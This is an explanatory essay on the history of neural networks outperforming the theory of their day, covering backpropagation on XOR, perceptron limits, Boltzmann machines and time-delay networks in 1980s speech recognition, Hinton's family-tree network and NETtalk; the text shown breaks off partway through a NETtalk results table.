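# When neural networks worked better than their theory: the main cases and the explanations that followed

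## What theory predicts about a neural network, and how a network can do better

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A designer chooses the number of units and the pattern of connections, and training on examples then sets the strengths. Neural networks recognise speech, label images and write text. Researchers have studied them mathematically since the mid-twentieth century, partly to predict what a given network can do.

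Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks train and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, and that engineers still find most of their training methods by trial and error. They call for a predictive theory modelled on physics and propose the name "learning mechanics" for it. The cases in which networks worked better than the theory of their day range from the speech recognisers of the 1980s to the language models of the 2020s, and they are of different kinds. Sorting them requires some understanding of how a network computes and how training changes it, which a network with a single hidden unit is enough to show.

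### A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a function of two on/off inputs. Its value is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise.

A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection that carries it, and adds up the products. In the simplest design the unit then outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give a network of such units for XOR. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, an output unit y, and between them a hidden unit h, which neither receives its activity from outside nor delivers the answer. The connection from h to y has weight −2 and every other connection has weight +1:

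h = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, otherwise 0

y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5, otherwise 0

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum at h | h | Sum at y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels their combined effect on the output unit. Without the hidden unit, the output unit would compute ordinary "or". The activity of the hidden units is the network's internal representation of the input. Here it is a single number, which marks the one case the output unit would otherwise get wrong.

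### How training sets the weights

Rumelhart and his co-authors worked out those weights by hand. Training has to reach a working set from a random start, and for that it needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are. This measure is the loss. A common choice is half the sum of the squared differences between each target t and the actual output y:

E = ½ Σ (t − y)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small steps. At each step it changes every weight w in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, in the downhill direction:

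Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. A threshold unit cannot be trained this way, because its output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, leaving no slope to follow. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore used a smooth unit, whose output, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), rises gradually from 0 to 1 as its total input s increases. This input includes a bias, which is a threshold with its sign reversed.

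For a weight that leads into the output unit the slope is easy to calculate, since the target is known. The hidden unit has no target. Nobody has laid down what it ought to do on any given input, and until the 1980s this was the main obstacle to training networks that had hidden units. Backpropagation gets round it by working out an error signal δ for the output unit and passing it backwards through the connections. In the small XOR network, with w for the weight from h to y, the signals are

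δ_y = (t − y) · y(1 − y)

δ_h = h(1 − h) · w · δ_y

and each weight then changes by η times the δ of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from. If a hidden unit feeds several others, its signal contains the sum of their signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The same rule applies to any number of layers.

A single learning step shows the effect. The network has the weights given above, but with smooth units instead of threshold units, and it receives the input (1, 1), for which the target is 0. The hidden unit's output is 0.62 and the output unit's is 0.56, which is far above the target. The output signal is −0.139, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the two direct connections fall from 1 to about 0.93. The hidden signal is positive, +0.065, because the hidden unit acts on the output through a negative weight, so more activity in it would lower the output.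 The weights from the inputs to the hidden unit therefore rise from 1 to about 1.03, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output moves from −2 to about −2.04. All five changes reduce the error on this input.

The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which makes the method practical. David Parker and Yann Le Cun arrived at similar methods at about the same time. The San Diego group published a short account in *Nature* the following year, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986).

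In one of the 1985 XOR runs, training took 558 sweeps through the four patterns to reach a solution, which differed from the design in the table. The hidden unit learned to turn on when neither input was on, and this kept the output off. The direct connections from the inputs to the output became negative, so they kept the output off when both inputs were on. Rumelhart and colleagues had not specified this arrangement, and they describe it as a sort of mirror image of their own network.

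### Three questions, and three ways to get ahead of the answers

Theorists have asked three questions about networks like this one: whether any setting of the weights computes the desired function (representation), whether training will find such a setting in a reasonable time (optimisation), and whether the trained network will also do well on examples outside its training set (generalisation). In Simon and colleagues' account, the earliest work was about representation. Generalisation became central once researchers began to treat learning as a statistical problem, and a classical theory of optimisation developed alongside it. For simple models, the combined theories gave clear guarantees on all three questions.

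Representation, optimisation and generalisation are separate questions. Training may never find a function that the network can represent, and a network that has merely memorised its training examples may fail on new ones. For XOR, one hidden unit is enough to represent the function. There was no proof that training would find the right weights, but Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and failed twice, both times at the same local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that extra hidden units shortened training, from an average of about 245 presentations with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. XOR does not test generalisation, because its four patterns are the only possible inputs. In speech or vision nearly every input is new, and theorists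 usually rely on a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new ones.

An experiment can get ahead of theory in three ways, and the difference matters for what one may conclude.

It may be that no theory made a prediction. The result then fills a gap and refutes nobody, however remarkable it looks.

In other cases, a theorem holds for the network but allows almost any outcome. Mathematicians call such a guarantee vacuous. For example, a proof that the error rate will be at most 100% is correct but useless. Good performance is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

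In the remaining situation, a prediction, or an expectation that people in the field held for stated reasons, turns out to be false. An experiment cannot overturn a valid theorem, but it can show that one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold for real networks, or that people had applied the theorem to networks it never covered. Claiming that a result contradicted an expectation also requires evidence that somebody held the expectation beforehand. The best evidence is a text written before the result. A participant's later recollection is weaker, because people tend to exaggerate a surprise when they retell it.

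### The perceptron: a guarantee, a proof and a guess

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is a first test of these distinctions. In its basic form it is one threshold unit whose weights change only after a mistake. The teaching chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* gives the rule for these changes. If the unit comes on when it should be off, the rule subtracts the input from the weights and raises the threshold by one. If the unit stays off when it should be on, the rule does the reverse.

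Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure succeeds whenever success is possible. If any setting of the weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the rule will reach a correct setting after a finite number of corrections. The theorem also has a quantitative form. Count the threshold as one more weight, on an input that is always 1, and start with all weights at zero. Let R be the length of the longest input vector, and let γ, the margin, be the distance from the boundary of some correct solution to the nearest example. Then

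number of corrections ≤ (R/γ)²

The proof uses two bounds on the length of the weight vector. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the correct solution, so after n corrections the vector is at least nγ long. Each correction also adds at most R² to the vector's squared length, so the vector is at most R√n long. Together, these bounds give nγ ≤ R√n, so n is at most (R/γ)².

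This is a strong answer to the question about optimisation, and it rests on a condition about representation that XOR does not meet. To compute XOR, a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

0 < θ

w₁ > θ

w₂ > θ

w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the middle two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last inequality. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit divides the square with one straight line. No straight line puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and the other two corners on the other.

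XOR is a toy problem, but the same contradiction arises in problems that people cared about. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) studies perceptrons, machines that process a picture in two stages. Each of many fixed features is computed from part of the picture, and a single threshold unit then compares a weighted sum of the results with a threshold. Only the weights and the threshold can change. If a feature may depend on the whole picture, a perceptron can trivially compute any function, so the interesting theorems restrict what each feature can depend on. One of these theorems states that no perceptron whose features each cover a region of limited diameter can tell whether a figure is connected (all in one piece).

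The argument uses a long figure that is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. No feature is wide enough to cover both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum. If either change alone lifts the sum over the threshold, both together lift it higher, and the machine wrongly accepts the figure with both ends changed as connected. These are the XOR inequalities, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

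Perceptrons do little better when each feature can examine points anywhere in the picture but only a limited number of them. On a 100 by 100 grid that wraps around at the edges, a perceptron for connectedness needs features that each examine many hundreds of points. A perceptron for parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd, needs at least one feature that examines every point. This includes XOR, which is parity with two points.

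Minsky and Papert also argued that the convergence theorem, though true, was uninformative. A physical perceptron has a finite number of possible weight settings, so it could find a correct one, if one exists, by trying them all. A guarantee of eventual success therefore adds nothing unless it also shows that learning is reasonably fast. In the formula above, learning time depends on the margin, which can be tiny. They reported that for some geometric patterns, learning time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points in the picture.

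No network had done better than the theory predicted. Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* that the hundred or so groups that experimented with perceptrons had mostly disappointing results. They said the machines did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and that bigger machines or longer runs seldom helped much. Minsky and Papert were hostile to this research and declined on principle to name most of the work they criticised, but the results they described agree with their proofs, which still hold.

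Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that, with enough hidden units, there is always a recoding of the inputs that makes the required function computable. The common story that the two believed no neural network could compute XOR is therefore wrong. They lacked a learning rule for hidden units as powerful as the perceptron's, and they doubted that the perceptron's attractions, including its learning theorem, would carry over to machines with more layers. In a well-remembered passage, which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, dates to 1969, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Two years later they told funding agencies that almost nothing was known about what a network with one hidden layer could compute, but that they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron.

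O'Toole calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems too harsh for a sentence that its authors labelled an intuition and paired with a call for research to confirm or reject it. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* goes further than their own wording when it says they believed that no general learning procedure for several layers could be found. On either reading, they stated their expectation and gave reasons for it before the result was known, and it turned out to be wrong. By 1985 backpropagation was training hidden units to compute XOR, and parity with up to eight inputs. Those were small problems, and the critics were right that no convergence theorem guaranteed success, but they were wrong to infer that little would come of continuing without one.

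Rumelhart and colleagues compared backpropagation with the learning procedure for the Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units that behave partly at random. That procedure also trains hidden units, but it requires connections to have equal strength in both directions, and the network has to reach equilibrium in two phases before any weight can change.

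## Boltzmann machines in speech recognition, 1985 to 1991

Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley described the Boltzmann machine in a series of papers between 1983 and 1985, thinking mainly of still images. Speech researchers took an interest almost at once, because some of them wanted an alternative to the method their whole field relied on.

That method was the hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM treats a word or a speech sound as a chain of states, moving from one to the next with a certain probability. Each state has its own probability distribution over short slices of sound. To recognise a recording, a program works out which word's model would most probably have produced it. Bridle and Moore (1984), in *Boltzmann Machines for Speech Pattern Processing*, wrote that all modern speech recognisers used variations of this approach. They valued its efficient search and its clear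 measure of how well an interpretation fits the data. But they objected that the efficiency depends on the model having very little memory of what it has already produced, so it can hardly represent dependencies between distant parts of an utterance. In a Boltzmann machine, any unit can influence any other. They also rejected the rule-based programs that some colleagues preferred, because a speech signal does not consist of symbols.

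### How the machine settles on an interpretation

Bridle and Moore illustrated the idea with a small network whose units stand for phonetic terms. One unit stands for the sound /p/, another for "stop" (a consonant made by blocking the air) and another for "bilabial" (made with both lips). Connections have a weight of +2 between terms that belong together and −2 between terms that exclude each other. Each unit also has a bias of −1, which makes it less likely to turn on without support from other units.

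Every pattern of on and off units has a single number attached to it, its energy. With s = 1 for a unit that is on and s = 0 for one that is off,

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j − Σ b_i s_i

where the first sum runs over all pairs of units and b is the bias. If only /p/ is on, the energy is +1. Turning on "stop" as well brings it down to 0, because the connection contributes −2 and the second bias +1. Adding "bilabial" brings it to −1. The complete, consistent description of the sound therefore has the lowest energy of the three, and contradictory descriptions have high energies.

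To find a low-energy state, the machine picks one unit at a time and compares the energies of the whole network with that unit off and on. The difference is

Δ_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j + b_i

A machine that always chose the lower energy would stop in the first local minimum it reached. The Boltzmann machine instead turns the unit on with probability

p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ_i/T))

and so it sometimes moves uphill. T is called the temperature, by analogy with physics. Suppose an input holds /p/ on. The difference for "stop" is then 2 − 1 = 1, and the unit comes on with a probability of 52% at temperature 10, 73% at temperature 1, and almost 100% at temperature 0.1. In simulated annealing the temperature starts high, so that the network moves about freely, and then falls slowly, so that it settles.

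If the network runs for long enough at a fixed temperature, it reaches equilibrium. It goes on changing state, but the relative probability of any two states A and B then depends only on their energies:

P(A)/P(B) = e^(−(E_A − E_B)/T)

This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. At temperature 1, the full description of /p/ is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as /p/ alone.

### The learning rule

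Bridle and Moore chose their weights by hand. A Boltzmann machine that learns has to find them from examples, including those of its hidden units. It does so by comparing its behaviour in two phases. In the first, each training pattern clamps the visible units, meaning that it holds them in fixed states, and only the hidden units change. In the second, the machine runs freely. (In a version for classification, the inputs stay clamped in both phases and only the outputs are released.) In each phase the machine records how often every pair of connected units is on together at equilibrium. With p⁺ for the clamped frequency and p⁻ for the free one, the rule is

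Δw_ij = ε (p⁺_ij − p⁻_ij)

where ε is the learning rate. If two units are on together 60% of the time with data clamped and 40% of the time without, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. The change makes the pair more likely to come on together when the machine runs freely, which brings its free behaviour closer to the data. When the frequencies agree for every pair, learning stops.

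The rule follows from the Boltzmann distribution. The logarithm of the probability of a complete state is

ln P = −E/T − ln Q

where Q is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small increase in w_ij changes the first term in proportion to s_i s_j, which is 1 if both units are on, and changes ln Q in proportion to the average of s_i s_j in the free-running machine. The slope of ln P is the difference between the two, divided by T. Averaging over the training patterns, and over the states of the hidden units while each pattern is clamped, gives

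∂G/∂w_ij = −(p⁺_ij − p⁻_ij)/T

G measures the mismatch between the distribution of the training patterns and the distribution the free-running machine produces, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The learning rule is gradient descent on G, and updating each weight requires information only from the two units it joins.

In practice the frequencies are hard to obtain. Bengio (1991) notes in his McGill doctoral thesis, *Artificial Neural Networks and their Application to Sequence Recognition*, that on an ordinary computer the machine has to complete an annealing run for every pattern in both phases, and that short measurements give a noisy slope and slow learning. In the example above, if the machine estimated each of the two frequencies from ten independent readings, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.22, slightly more than the difference of 0.2 itself.

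### Doubts on record in June 1985

David Bounds, a colleague of Moore's at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory in Malvern, gave the clearest statement of what might go wrong. In *Boltzmann Machines and Artificial Intelligence*, Bounds (1985) called the machine a significant step forward and hoped that it would help to build medical and military advice systems. He also asked whether a new generation of scientists was falling into the traps that had caught the perceptron researchers. Like the perceptron, the Boltzmann machine was guaranteed to succeed eventually, but not within any particular time. Bounds wrote that the crucial question was how fast it would learn, and that nobody knew.

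One difficulty was the number of possible patterns, which is 2^v for a machine with v visible units. Bounds compared this with the number of weights and biases in a fully connected machine with h hidden units, which is (v + h)[1 + (v + h − 1)/2]. For the number of weights and biases to match the number of patterns, h has to grow exponentially with v. By this count, a perfect model of 20 visible units would need about 1,430 hidden units, and one of 40 visible units would need about 1.5 million. Bounds concluded that a useful machine would have to use the best approximate model instead. However, the argument applies to arbitrary collections of patterns, and the sounds of a language are far from arbitrary. It did not establish how good an approximate model of speech could be.

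Bounds was more worried about local minima in G. Annealing helps the machine escape from poor states when it searches for low energies, but the search for good weights is separate and involves about n² weights for n units. Annealing that search as well would have meant running many complete annealings at every step, which required far too much computation. Hinton's group had used a less demanding method, measuring the frequencies over only a short time, and the resulting noise occasionally pushed the weights uphill in G. Bounds called this ad hoc. He found it hard to see how large machines could form good models for useful applications unless somebody found a good way to search for weights.

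Bounds also ran experiments on the encoder, a toy problem that Hinton's group had devised. In it, two groups of four visible units are connected only through two hidden units. When one unit in the first group is on, its partner in the second group should come on. The two hidden units have only four on/off combinations, so the machine has to learn a different one for each pair. In ten runs it needed a median of 114 learning cycles, close to the 110 that Hinton's group had found.

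A network of ten units has only 1,024 states, so Bounds could calculate the exact average energy and compare it with the value that annealing gave. The two differed by about 16%, which he judged acceptable only because energies fluctuate so much in a small network. The inventors had allowed each unit 80 opportunities to change state before taking measurements, whereas physicists who simulated solids and liquids usually allowed at least 1,000. In a machine with hundreds or thousands of units, the size that Bounds thought useful applications would require, the fluctuations would be relatively smaller and the short schedule would no longer be adequate. To get good answers from an encoder with 40 units in each group, the inventors had already had to anneal for twice as long at each temperature and cool the network to half the usual final temperature.

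Bounds also tried coding "off" as −1 instead of 0. The machines did not learn faster, and they became much more sensitive to temperature. He had a plausible reason to expect an improvement. With "off" as 0, a pair of units affects the energy only when both are on, whereas with −1 every pair contributes. With the usual coding, the median learning time stayed between 89 and 114 cycles as he varied the temperatures from half to one and a half times their standard values. With −1, none of ten machines had learned the task after 400 cycles at the lowest setting, and only four had at the highest. He suspected that the energy surface had become too spiky to search, but had not confirmed it.

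Bounds had identified the approximations that made learning computationally feasible and had reasons to think they would no longer hold as the machines grew, but this was not a prediction that Boltzmann machines would fail at speech.

### The first speech experiments

Richard Prager, Tim Harrison and Frank Fallside published the first substantial test, *Boltzmann Machines for Speech Recognition*, in 1986. They trained a machine of 2,000 units to tell apart the eleven steady vowels of English, and it identified the vowel correctly 85% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. The machine was in the size range that Bounds had thought necessary for useful work, and learning had not broken down. But eleven sustained vowels are a very small part of speech recognition, and a 15% error rate on them would be far too high for a practical recogniser.

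At McGill, Yoshua Bengio and Renato De Mori compared Boltzmann machines and backpropagation networks with their own HMMs in *Use of neural networks for the recognition of place of articulation* (1988). The task was to identify where in the mouth a speaker forms a vowel. Both kinds of network did as well as the HMMs or better, and their performance declined gradually as units failed. The comparison depends on how good those HMMs were, and the task suited a network because it required one decision about each vowel and no division of running speech into words.

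Bengio's thesis describes one such experiment in detail. The task was to sort vowels into front, central and back, with only 72 training examples. A program cut the vowels out of isolated words by several speakers and found the main lines in each vowel's spectrum, the frequencies at which it carries most energy. The input units formed a grid, with frequency along one side and energy along the other, and each spectral line turned on one point in the grid. Bengio and his colleagues measured frequencies relative to the lowest line, which roughly tracks the pitch of the voice. They also used coarse coding, in which each line also partly activates the neighbouring points, so that similar vowels produce overlapping inputs.

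| Input to the Boltzmann machine | Error on new vowels |
|---|---|
| Relative frequencies, coarse coding | 4.2% |
| Absolute frequencies instead of relative | 5.6% |
| One graded energy value per frequency band | 8.3% |
| No coarse coding | 9.7% |

A backpropagation network did slightly worse than the best of these. The percentages correspond to 3, 4, 6 and 7 errors in 72, so if the test set was as small as the training set, the codings differed by at most four vowels. That difference is too small to rank the codings with confidence or to show that one learning method is better than the other.

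### Good results from 72 examples

Bengio called it "a surprising result" that networks with several tens of thousands of weights generalised so well to new vowels after so few examples. He was referring to both the backpropagation network and the Boltzmann machine, and nothing in the thesis suggests that the Boltzmann machine in particular had surprised him.

He had a theoretical reason to expect otherwise. Statistical learning theory measures a network's flexibility by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that it can label in every possible way. The more flexible the network, the more examples it takes to be sure that success in training will carry over. The thesis cites a bound for feedforward networks of threshold units. If the error on the training examples is below ε/2, the error on new ones will almost certainly stay below ε, provided that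 the number of examples is of the order of

(W/ε) log(N/ε)

where W is the number of weights and N the number of units. For 30,000 weights and a target error of 5%, the first factor alone is 600,000. Bengio had 72 examples.

The good result does not contradict the bound, which gives a number of examples that is enough, so a network may do well with fewer. The bound also applies to a simpler type of unit. But elsewhere in the thesis Bengio drew a stronger lesson from the theory, writing that good generalisation is impossible if the training set is limited and the network's freedom is not. The vowel networks nearly fit that description, yet they generalised well.

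Bengio conjectured that two things had made the networks less flexible in practice than their weights suggested: the input coding, and the fact that he and his colleagues had stopped training well before the error reached its minimum, so that the weights had covered only part of their range. The table gives the first idea some support, because the error more than doubled without coarse coding, although the numbers are small. For the second, he cited other researchers' work on early stopping. His experiment did not separate the two effects.

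The learning rule had a sound derivation, but the theory had two gaps. The derivation assumed that the machine reached equilibrium and that the measured frequencies were exact, so it did not explain why short annealing and noisy measurements were good enough. It also did not cover new examples. The experiments showed that approximate training and generalization to new examples both worked on small problems, but they did not explain why.

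### New speakers, new vowels and built-in knowledge

By the time of his thesis, Bengio had largely moved to backpropagation, and only one of the experiments he reports, on front, central and back vowels, used a Boltzmann machine. The Malvern laboratory made a similar move. In *The Multi-Layer Perceptron as a Tool for Speech Pattern Processing Research*, Peeling, Moore and Tomlinson presented the layered network as a way to discover representations of speech. HMM training estimates the probabilities within a given model, and they wanted methods that would also learn some of the model's structure. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained a network to distinguish noisy patterns resembling formants, the bands of strong frequencies that characterise vowels, and the network developed its own set of filters. In 1989, researchers at ATR, a Japanese telecommunications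 research institute, tried a deterministic Boltzmann machine, which avoids sampling noise by replacing the random on/off states with average activities.

The most demanding test of generalisation at McGill used vowels that were not in the networks' training data. Bengio, De Mori and Piero Cosi trained three backpropagation networks to identify properties of vowels instead of their names. One network estimated how far forward in the mouth the speaker formed the vowel, and another how high, each on a scale of five positions. The third identified whether the vowel was tense or lax. Their error rates on new examples were 4.6%, 5.7% and 5.4% respectively.

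The team then described the missing sounds in these terms, using phonetic knowledge and no recordings. The name of the letter U, for example, starts high and at the front of the mouth and moves to high and back. The name of Y starts high and back, passes through a low central position and ends high at the front. To read a position from the network, they took the weighted average of its five outputs:

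c = Σ i·y_i / Σ y_i

where y_i is the activity of output i. A simple pattern matcher followed this value over time and looked for one of the described sequences. It recognised the untrained vowels and diphthongs with an error rate of 7.5%.

This is better evidence of generalisation than a low error on more recordings of familiar vowels, because the networks had learned something about tongue position that held for sounds outside their training set. But people had chosen the properties and written the descriptions, and the success was limited to isolated words. On TIMIT, a collection of continuous speech by many American speakers, the vowel networks did better with one output per vowel. Bengio suggested that the target positions assumed careful pronunciation, while in running speech each sound affects its neighbours. For stop and nasal consonants in the same collection, though, outputs for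 phonetic properties reduced the error from about 30% to 28.7%, and further outputs for the neighbouring sounds reduced it to 27%.

Knowledge of speech helped most when researchers built it into the network's design. A fully connected network trained to distinguish "m" from "n" in the spoken names of the letters had a 15% error rate on new speakers. Phoneticians knew that the best clue is the brief transition from the vowel to the consonant. Bengio's group therefore gave the network separate outputs for the transitions and a longer stretch of sound as input, restricted each hidden unit in the first layer to a narrow band of frequencies, and added a second network to track the sequence. The error rate fell to 2.6%. The test set had only 38 recordings, so this was a fall from about six mistakes to one, which is still substantial.

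Networks that specialised in different kinds of sound had an error rate of 9.5% on a harder set of ten easily confused words (the names of eight letters such as "b", "d" and "v", plus "e" and "three"). They were trained on 70 speakers and tested on ten others. Bengio considered this comparable with another group's result for nine letters spoken by men only. In *Use of Multi-Layered Networks for Coding Speech with Phonetic Features*, Bengio, Cardin and colleagues (1988) also combined network training with expertise in speech, and preferred a model of human hearing to a standard frequency analysis for vowel-like sounds.

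### The time-delay network

A /b/ is the same sound whether it comes early or late in a recording, but a plain layered network does not use this fact. In 1984 Bridle and Moore recommended repeating the same connections, with the same weights, at every point along the time axis. They proposed this for Boltzmann machines, but it proved most successful with backpropagation.

Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, including Hinton, built a time-delay neural network at ATR and described it in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1987). Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a few successive slices of sound through the same weights at every position. A second hidden layer does the same with the activity of the first, and the output for each phoneme adds up the evidence over the whole recording. The network therefore has far fewer independent weights than connections, and it can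 detect a feature learned at one moment at any other.

The task was to distinguish /b/, /d/ and /g/, three short consonants that are easy to confuse. Waibel and colleagues tested the network on 1,946 recordings from three Japanese speakers and compared it with several HMMs they had trained on the same task. The network identified 98.5% correctly (about 29 mistakes) and the best HMM 93.7% (about 123 mistakes).

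With nearly two thousand test items, chance cannot explain that difference. But the result was narrow, because the system learned each speaker separately and distinguished only three sounds, which people had already cut out of the surrounding speech. Shikano, Katagiri and colleagues (1988) wrote in *Neural Networks Applied to Speech Processing*, a survey of the work at ATR, that reports were beginning to appear of networks that matched conventional methods on tasks with few categories.

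Such results also have a fairly ordinary explanation. An HMM of the time described each slice of sound by a distribution with a simple form and treated successive slices as independent once the state was known. Real speech violates both assumptions, so a network that considers several slices together and assumes nothing about the form of their distribution can do better wherever the violations matter. Explaining how gradient descent managed to find suitable weights would still require the theory of local minima.

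### Hidden Markov models keep the field

A speech recogniser has to identify the sounds in a sentence without knowing in advance how many there are, how long each lasts, or where one ends and the next begins. HMMs handle all of this at once, because the search for the most probable sequence of states also divides the recording into sounds and words. A layered network with a fixed window does not solve these problems. Recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back into themselves, can in principle retain information for as long as necessary, but Bengio observed that in practice those trained by gradient descent tended to rely on the recent past.

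Many researchers therefore combined the methods. If a network learns to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the loss is the squared error, then with enough hidden units and data its outputs approach the probability of each class given the sound. An HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) · P(sound) / P(state)

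P(sound) is the same for every state, so it does not affect the choice between them. The network's output, divided by how common the state is, can replace the HMM's usual distribution. Bengio went further and trained the network and the HMM together. He passed the error signal from the HMM back into the network, so the network learned the features that most helped the whole system. In his thesis, he reports that recurrent networks did better combined with HMMs or similar methods of sequence analysis than on their own.

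Hybrids of this kind remained in use. Abbot, a large-vocabulary recogniser that took part in an American government evaluation in 1996, used a recurrent network inside an HMM framework. But most systems of the 1990s kept their conventional distributions. Networks with one hidden layer did not improve on them enough to justify a change, and the computers and training methods of the time were inadequate for training networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of speech. The main practical use of neural networks in speech became supplying extra features to conventional recognisers. In the years after 2006, deep networks, some of them pretrained with restricted Boltzmann machines, displaced those recognisers.

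## Hidden units that learned features no one specified

Bengio and his colleagues chose the phonetic properties that their vowel networks learned to output. A few years earlier, other researchers had begun to let training determine which features a network learned. They trained a network on examples of a task until it did the task well, then examined the hidden units to see which features of the input they responded to.

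### Two families and six hidden units

A neural network treats similar patterns of activity in similar ways, so what it learns about one concept carries over to any concept with a similar pattern. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, noted that many demonstrations of sensible generalisation had relied on the experimenter deciding in advance which concepts would have similar patterns. He wanted training to produce the patterns instead.

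His material was two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same structure. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and another person, such as "Colin has aunt Margaret". There were twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Across the two trees, 104 combinations of a person and a relationship have an answer. Where there are two, as with Colin's aunts, the network had to give both.

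The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. This coding makes any two people equally similar, and Hinton chose it to remove every clue to the features he hoped to find. The 24 person units connected only to a group of six hidden units, and the rest of the network received information about who the person was only through this bottleneck. Another six hidden units did the same for the relationship. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, which connected to a layer of six units and then to 24 output units, one per person.

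Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 combinations, going through them 1,500 times. After each change to the weights, he shrank them all by 0.2% so only those that helped reduce the error stayed large. By the end, the network answered all the training questions correctly.

The learned features were easy to inspect because only one person unit is on at a time, so the six weights leading from it determine that person's pattern on the hidden units. Hinton drew the 144 weights as black and white rectangles, with each Italian directly below the English counterpart, and read the features from them. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two families had very similar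 patterns and the network could use the same connections for both.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The questions probably didn't require it, because each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six relationship units did nothing but predict the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse", where the answer depends on the sex of the first person, would have created more pressure to encode a person's sex.

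He then tested the network on the four combinations he had held back. He trained and tested it twice, starting from different random weights, and it answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced these results, because during training the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers, so the direct correlations favoured those answers over the correct one. The network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, a sign that the two trees shared connections. But eight answers to four questions are weak evidence of generalisation, and in later experiments the network did poorly when many more facts were missing.

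The input coding contained no features, but other design choices helped the network learn them. Hinton had made the bottleneck narrow and the families exactly parallel, and no fact linked an English person to an Italian. Training made explicit the nationality and generation that were implicit in the facts. Hinton did not work out how the later layers combined these features into an answer, though researchers eventually did this for a network that learned modular addition.

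No theory had predicted that the network would fail. Hinton wrote that he would have liked to claim that the training facts implicitly contained the right way to generalise and that the network had extracted it. But to make that claim he would have needed a general theory of how one ought to generalise from examples, and he knew of none.

### NETtalk

Hinton had designed the regularities in his families himself. English spelling has regularities that no one designed for a network to learn, and it has many exceptions. For example, the letter "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial system of the time, converted spelling to pronunciation using a look-up table for common and irregular words and hand-written rules for the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to do this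 from examples.

NETtalk receives seven letters at a time and has to give the phoneme (the elementary speech sound) for the middle one. Each position has 29 input units for letters, punctuation and word boundaries, or 203 in all. The standard network has 80 hidden units, 26 output units and, by Sejnowski and Rosenberg's count, 18,629 weights. Twenty-one of the output units stand for features of articulation, such as "voiced" or "nasal", and the other five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer is the phoneme whose code best matches the output.

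| Hidden units | Training text | Correct after training | Correct on wider text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 words of a child's speech | 95% | 78% (next 439 words) |
| None | 1,000 common words | 82% | |
| 120 | 1,000 common words | 98% | 77% (20,012-word dictionary) |
| Two layers of 80 | 1,000 common words | 97% | 80% (same dictionary) |

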